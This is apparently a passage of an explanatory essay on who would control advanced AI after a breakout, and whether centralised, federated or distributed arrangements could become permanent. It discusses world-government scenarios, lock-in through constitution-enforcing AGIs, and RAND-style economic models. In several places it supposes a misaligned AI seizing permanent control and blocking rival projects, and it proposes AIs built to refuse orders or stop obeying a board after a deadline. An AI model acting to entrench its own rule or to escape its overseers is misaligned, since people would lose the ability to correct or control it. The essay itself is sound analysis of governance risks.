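| Distributed, with open weights | Anyone with a copy and enough chips | Anyone with a copy, but they can't refuse on behalf of others | Each owner for its own copy, and nobody for all of them |
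| Federated, with one shared AI | Members with enough votes | Members with enough votes to block a decision | Members with keys or switches, and the host country if it seizes the machines |
| Federated, with separate AIs under common rules | Each member for its own AI | Each member, within the rules | Each member for its own AI, while the central body can only suspend it from the shared system |

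## Does the final arrangement matter more than who gets ahead first?

Whoever controls an AI when it first becomes powerful may not control it fifty years later. A company could build powerful AI first and then lose control of it to its government, which might later share control with its allies. Some people conclude that the lasting arrangement matters more than who gets ahead first.

The case for focusing on the final arrangement is that it could last for centuries, while a breakout might be over in months. The same breakout can also lead to different final arrangements, so knowing who won wouldn't tell you how the world ended up.

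Even if the endpoint matters more than the breakout because it lasts longer, the breakout could still be the best time to influence it. A jury may take an hour to reach a verdict that sends someone to prison for 20 years. The sentence matters far more to the prisoner than that hour, but anyone who wants to change the sentence should try to persuade the jury. So the claim that the endpoint matters more is useful as advice only if something besides the breakout can change the endpoint, such as rules that projects accept beforehand or pressures that continue afterwards.

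Few people have worked on endpoints. The computer scientist David Duvenaud helped organise a workshop in July 2025 on what civilisation might settle into after AGI. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he says "there is still basically no plan or positive vision out there".

### What a winner could do with its lead

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *AGI and World Government* (Forethought, 2026) describes how an AI project could come to govern the world without setting out to. Somebody has to decide whom the first AGI obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board might be able to automate 99% of the economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. Unless somebody stopped it early, the project would be a world government in practice.

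They don't treat this as certain, since progress might slow or competitors might catch up. They also think a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up in charge, because its government can monitor and seize it. A government's own project is harder to stop, although other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts until that government shared the model's weights. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be even harder to resist.

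A winner could keep its power, or give it up by publishing the weights or handing them to political leaders. It could also have agreed before winning to a mandate that expires after a fixed number of years, as Intelsat's interim agreements did. MacAskill and Hadshar favour a time limit because designing a world government is very hard, and people would do it better after more thought and with AGI's help.

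These options show that one breakout can lead to very different endpoints. But most of the other recommendations are about who should win. MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer a project led by several democratic governments, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. They clearly expect the endpoint to depend on who wins.

One argument for a coalition of democracies over a global democracy compares ratios. Going from one ruler to a coalition that represents 500 million people makes the number of people represented 500 million times larger. Going from that coalition to the whole world makes it only 16 times larger. On this argument, avoiding a dictatorship does much more for the variety of moral views in charge than including everyone does. That may be right about variety, but it has little bearing on fairness to the 7.5 billion people outside the coalition.

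MacAskill and Hadshar would offer outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, partly because a country that expected foreigners to rule it might steal the weights or bomb the data centres first. They make all these recommendations tentatively, and claim only that the risk of an accidental world government makes them more attractive.

### If the winner chooses the endpoint

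One objection is that if whoever gets ahead first chooses the final arrangement, the way to influence that arrangement is to influence who gets ahead. Beren Millidge's *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) points out that under an AI singleton, people would own property only for as long as the AI allowed it. Forecasts about who will hold wealth after AGI therefore rest on an unstated assumption that no singleton takes over. If one does, nearly everything depends on the values it starts with.

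The strength of this objection depends on how differently the possible winners would behave. Suppose company A would share power 60% of the time and company B 40% of the time. Helping A win instead of B would raise the chance of sharing by 20 percentage points. An agreement that made either company share 90% of the time would raise it by 30 points if A won and 50 points if B won, and nobody would have to predict the winner. But if A would share 95% of the time and B only 5%, and B could ignore any agreement, it would matter much more which company won.

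*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress takes off. A company with a one-in-three chance of winning everything might gladly accept a guaranteed third, but once it has won, it has no selfish reason to give up the other two-thirds.

A misaligned AI that gets ahead first is a harder problem, because its developers' promises wouldn't constrain it. In Millidge's account, a more careful team close behind couldn't help if the first team's AI had already taken over. The damage therefore depends on whether the first AI can prevent a second attempt.

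If it can, the breakout decides the outcome, and no plan for sharing power afterwards will help. This is a strong reason to put alignment first, but a weaker reason to care which company or country leads, unless some are much more careful than others.

People also object that no arrangement stays fixed. A newsletter post about a RAND study, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, describes how Britain lost its lead in machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors as others copied and caught up. Competition could likewise erode a designed balance among AIs. But this objection weakens both sides of the dispute, because if every arrangement is temporary, there may be no final arrangement, and whoever gets ahead first won't stay ahead either.

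The belief that the first country to reach AGI will gain a permanent advantage could do harm even if it is false. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn that countries may race recklessly because they expect that advantage to be overwhelming and lasting. They recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country has less reason to cut corners on safety if it expects to survive coming second.

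### Does the first design become irreversible?

Williams (2025), in *Intelligence Sequencing and the Path-Dependence of Intelligence Evolution*, argues that whichever kind of advanced intelligence dominates first determines the long-term outcome. The paper contrasts AGI, which Williams expects to be centralised and competitive, with "decentralized collective intelligence", a network of many minds that solve problems together without a central controller. In Williams's account, AGI that dominates first accumulates resources and removes the benefit of cooperating, whereas cooperation sustains itself if the network dominates first. Williams wants governments to delay AGI and fund the decentralised alternative, arguing that it would be too late to align AGI after it arrives.

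Early choices can have lasting effects. Most English-language keyboards still use the QWERTY layout, which dates from the typewriters of the 1870s. But Williams makes the much stronger claim that the first design of advanced AI will be irreversible, and supports it with analogies and equations. Williams proposes simulations and historical studies that could test the claim, but doesn't carry any out.

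The first equation is d*S*/d*t* = *f*(*S*, λ), where *S* is how centralised the world is and λ stands for outside influences such as regulation. Williams says that *f* has thresholds beyond which the world can't turn back, but never specifies *f*, and so assumes irreversibility without explaining it. Williams also accepts that a strong enough outside influence could reverse the change, so reversing it would be difficult but not impossible.

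The second equation comes from evolutionary game theory:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*P*<sub>C</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub>)

Here *x* is the share of AIs that cooperate, *P*<sub>C</sub> is the payoff from cooperating and *P*<sub>D</sub> is the payoff from competing. If the payoffs are fixed, this equation implies the opposite of what Williams wants to show. When cooperation has the higher payoff, the share of cooperators rises to almost 100%, whether it starts at 1% or 99%. It falls to almost zero from either starting point if competition has the higher payoff.

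The starting point would matter only if the payoffs changed with *x*. For example, if *P*<sub>C</sub> − *P*<sub>D</sub> equalled *x* − 0.6, cooperation would take over in any world with more than 60% cooperators and die out in any with fewer. Payoffs could easily depend on *x* in this way, because a shared network is more useful when more AIs belong to it. Williams suggests that early dominance changes the incentives, but leaves that effect out of the equation.

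In the third equation, newcomers join each network in proportion to the connections it already has. If the AGI network has 60% of the connections, the next newcomer has a 60% chance of joining it. Provided each newcomer adds one connection, the network's expected share stays at 60%. Early luck could have permanent effects under this rule, but there is no threshold beyond which one network takes everything. Such a threshold would require the bigger network to attract more than its proportional share. If newcomers joined in proportion to the square of each network's connections, a network with 60% of the connections would attract about 69% of newcomers, and its lead would keep growing.

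Williams also likens the arrival of AGI to a phase transition, such as a liquid turning into a gas. The comparison gives little support to the idea that the resulting arrangement would be permanent, because a gas can turn back into a liquid when it cools.

The paper also barely allows for several rival AGIs, or for separately owned AGIs that follow common rules. It is best read as a hypothesis that large AI networks may benefit from increasing returns to scale. If they do, early choices will be hard to undo, but the paper gives no evidence about how hard.

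### When does the starting point matter?

A simple illustration shows how much depends on whether designs can change back. Its rates are guesses, because nobody knows the real ones.

Imagine thousands of worlds with advanced AI. Each year, every centralised world has a 2% chance of becoming distributed, and every distributed world has a 5% chance of becoming centralised. In the long run, equal numbers of worlds switch in each direction. If *C* is the share of centralised worlds, then 0.02*C* = 0.05(1 − *C*), so *C* is 5 ÷ 7, or about 71%, whatever mix of designs the worlds start with. The effect of the starting design shrinks by 7% a year, so half of it is gone after about ten years.

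Now suppose that centralised and federated worlds are both permanent. A distributed world has a 5% chance each year of becoming centralised and a 2% chance of becoming federated. Five of every seven worlds that change become centralised, so a distributed world again ends up centralised 71% of the time, while a world that starts centralised always stays that way.

| Can designs change back? | Starting design | Centralised after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
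|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Centralised | 85% | 72% | 71% |
| Yes | Distributed | 37% | 70% | 71% |
| No | Centralised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No | Distributed | 37% | 70% | 71% |

The figures for worlds that start distributed are the same whether or not designs can change back. The real world is closer to distributed than centralised, because several companies and countries compete today. People could therefore measure how quickly it was centralising without learning whether they could ever reverse the change.

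Halving the 5% rate lowers the 71% to 56% in both cases (2.5 ÷ 4.5). If designs can change back, the long-run outcome depends only on the rates, not on who gets ahead first. If they can't, a breakout that leads straight to a permanent centralised design determines the outcome, whatever the rates are.

The real situation may be a mixture. Suppose there is a 30% chance that one project breaks out and makes its rule permanent, and that otherwise the world starts distributed and later settles into one of the two permanent designs. The chance of ending up centralised is then 80%. Halving the chance of a breakout lowers this to 76%, while halving the 5% rate at which a distributed world becomes permanently centralised lowers it to 69%.

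If the chance of such a breakout were 80%, the overall chance would be 94%. Halving the chance of a breakout would lower the overall chance to 83%, while halving the rate would lower it to 91%. With these numbers, preventing a breakout is the better target when the chance of one is above about 53%. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore choose different priorities if one expects a sudden runaway and the other expects a close race.

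Getting ahead first can decide the final arrangement only if at least two arrangements are possible and hard to leave. If every other design could turn into a centralised one, and a centralised one could never change back, the world would eventually be centralised in every case. Getting ahead first would affect only how soon that happened and who was in charge.

The starting point can also matter when designs don't last forever. Suppose centralised and federated worlds each have a 0.1% chance a year of breaking up into a distributed one. After a century, 96% of the worlds that started centralised would be centralised, compared with only 6% of those that started federated. Half of that difference would remain after almost 700 years, so the effect would be practically permanent for anyone planning for their grandchildren.

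### How much does a longer lead help?

An economic model from the RAND Corporation also suggests that what happens after a breakout can matter more than the size of the original lead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, simulated a leading and a following economy 4,000 times under widely varying assumptions. In the model, better AI led to wider use, which produced data that improved the AI, and the extra income paid for more chips. The spread of technology to the follower tended to narrow the gap.

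The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Whatever its length, the forces that close gaps outweighed those that widen them in only about a fifth of the runs. A longer head start did make very large income gaps more common. The leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 42% of the runs with a 3-month head start and 60% of those with a 24-month one.

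The first result is largely built into the equations. They are mostly linear, so whether a gap grows depends on the strength of the feedbacks and not on the gap's size. The "fifth" also depends on which assumptions Sytsma allowed. In more than 60% of the range for one crucial number, AI progress feeds on itself strongly enough for a technological lead to widen, so the result doesn't mean there is an 80% chance of runaway dominance.

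Sytsma also simulated restrictions that took effect once the leader's income was five times the follower's, slowing the leader's technology and its growth in hardware. The strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 12% of the runs with it. The 93% figure comes from only about 80 runs, because nearly all the extreme gaps involved self-reinforcing progress. If AI does accelerate its own development, restrictions imposed only after proof of a runaway could come too late to stop it.

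Sytsma argues that governments should therefore ask how large the lead is, which feedbacks are operating, and whether those feedbacks are getting stronger. Sytsma doesn't claim that economic dominance would be permanent or would bring political control. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that building AGI first wouldn't automatically make the United States or China dominant.

### What could make a design permanent?

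In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that lock-in could become possible soon after AGI. AGI could free rulers from death and disloyal successors, and give them institutions that reliably carry out their wishes.

Drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, MacAskill describes how a dominant government could preserve a constitution indefinitely. The government would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and design every police and military AI to obey it. It would keep copies of the AGI in several places in case of an attack. Later versions might drift from the original goals as they learned, so the government would periodically reload the original AGI to check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

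Two countries could preserve a treaty in much the same way. Each would need to verify that all of the other's military and police AIs would obey the treaty, which would take much better methods for determining an AI's goals than exist today.

A distributed world could become permanent without any such agreement. If defending territory became far easier than conquering it, even weak powers could keep what they had. MacAskill thinks this might happen if people settle other star systems. The first owners could then keep those systems indefinitely, so the rules for sharing them out would matter a great deal.

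| Design | What could make it permanent | What could keep it open to change |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | An AGI that enforces one constitution and has no rival | An expiry date that outsiders have the power to enforce |
| Federated | A treaty that every member's military and police AIs obey | Workable rules for amending the treaty, and a real ability to leave |
| Distributed | Technology that makes defence much easier than attack | Trade, migration and limits on how much any owner may accumulate |

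Leaders wouldn't need all this technology at the start. They might secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure it for another 20, and use those 20 to secure it for 40 more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

In the earlier illustration, if the chance of change stays at 2% a year, a centralised world has about a 13% chance of lasting a century unchanged, and it will almost certainly change eventually. But if its leaders can halve that rate every ten years, it has about a 67% chance of never changing. A design could therefore look reversible in its first decade and still be permanent.

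The illustration also leaves out the rulers' values, so a world under a tolerant government and one under a sadistic dictator count as the same design. MacAskill cares more about which values persist than about which regime does. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, that country's system of government might later change completely, but the outcome could still depend on which country won. This is probably the best reason to care about who gets ahead first even if the design stays open to change.

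A dictator could choose to give up power, as MacAskill acknowledges. But people who seize power are more likely than most to want to keep it, and nobody could force a world dictator to listen to opposing arguments.

MacAskill personally estimates that events this century will settle about a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be. His estimate assumes that AGI arrives fairly soon and speeds up technology enormously. Some methods of making an arrangement permanent also need alignment to work extremely well. A government couldn't rely on an AI to preserve a constitution for a thousand years if developers couldn't make one keep its goals for ten. A misaligned AI might still make its own rule permanent, though.

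### Can a temporary arrangement stay temporary?

If people are likely to choose badly at first, it makes sense to avoid a permanent choice. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes aiming for a society that is on track for an excellent future but hasn't decided what that future should be. MacAskill, its author, calls this a "waystation" that would keep catastrophic risks very low, keep many options open, and give people time to debate what they value. He points out that earlier generations' utopias often look horrifying now, and today's would probably look just as bad to people who knew more.

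A waystation also has to resist anyone who wants to end the debate, so even a plan to avoid lock-in would have to lock in a few rules. MacAskill says a waystation might need to be stable enough not to be easily overthrown. A ban on seizing permanent power, for example, would be useless if the next government could easily repeal it.

The interim project that MacAskill and Hadshar propose has a similar difficulty, because its leaders may not want to step down. The Roman Republic normally limited its dictators to six months, and for centuries they gave up the office. Sulla then took it without a time limit, and Caesar later became dictator for life. A leader who controlled a superintelligence would have far more power than Caesar had with his legions.

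Much depends on what happens if the members can't agree on new terms by the deadline. If the old terms continue, whoever benefits from them has a reason to stall. In MacAskill's plan for an international project, the US would hold 52% of the equity, so it might be content to let the talks drag on. If the project's authority lapses instead, nobody may be in charge of a very powerful AI. A safer default might be for the AI to keep hospitals and power grids running but refuse to train a successor or accept new military orders until the members agree.

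The technology that could keep a government in power permanently might also help to remove it on time. Developers could train the project's AIs to stop obeying the interim board after a certain date. The board might try to retrain the AIs before then, so other members would need to inspect every change and hold some of the keys required to make changes. They would also need to keep enough chips and expertise of their own to make a threat to leave believable.

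Voting rules could become outdated even faster than the leaders. MacAskill and Hadshar want each country to have a fixed share of the votes because a country might use AGI to create huge numbers of digital citizens. Suppose two member countries each start with 50 million people, and one doubles its population every year while the other stays the same size. After ten years, the growing country would have 1,024 times as many people and, if every person had a vote, 99.9% of the votes. Fixed shares would prevent this takeover, but each citizen of the larger country would have about a thousandth of the influence of a citizen of the smaller one. This gap would widen if the growth continued, so fixed shares are much easier to defend for ten years than for a thousand. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge the tension between preventing a takeover and giving citizens equal influence, but they don't resolve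 it.
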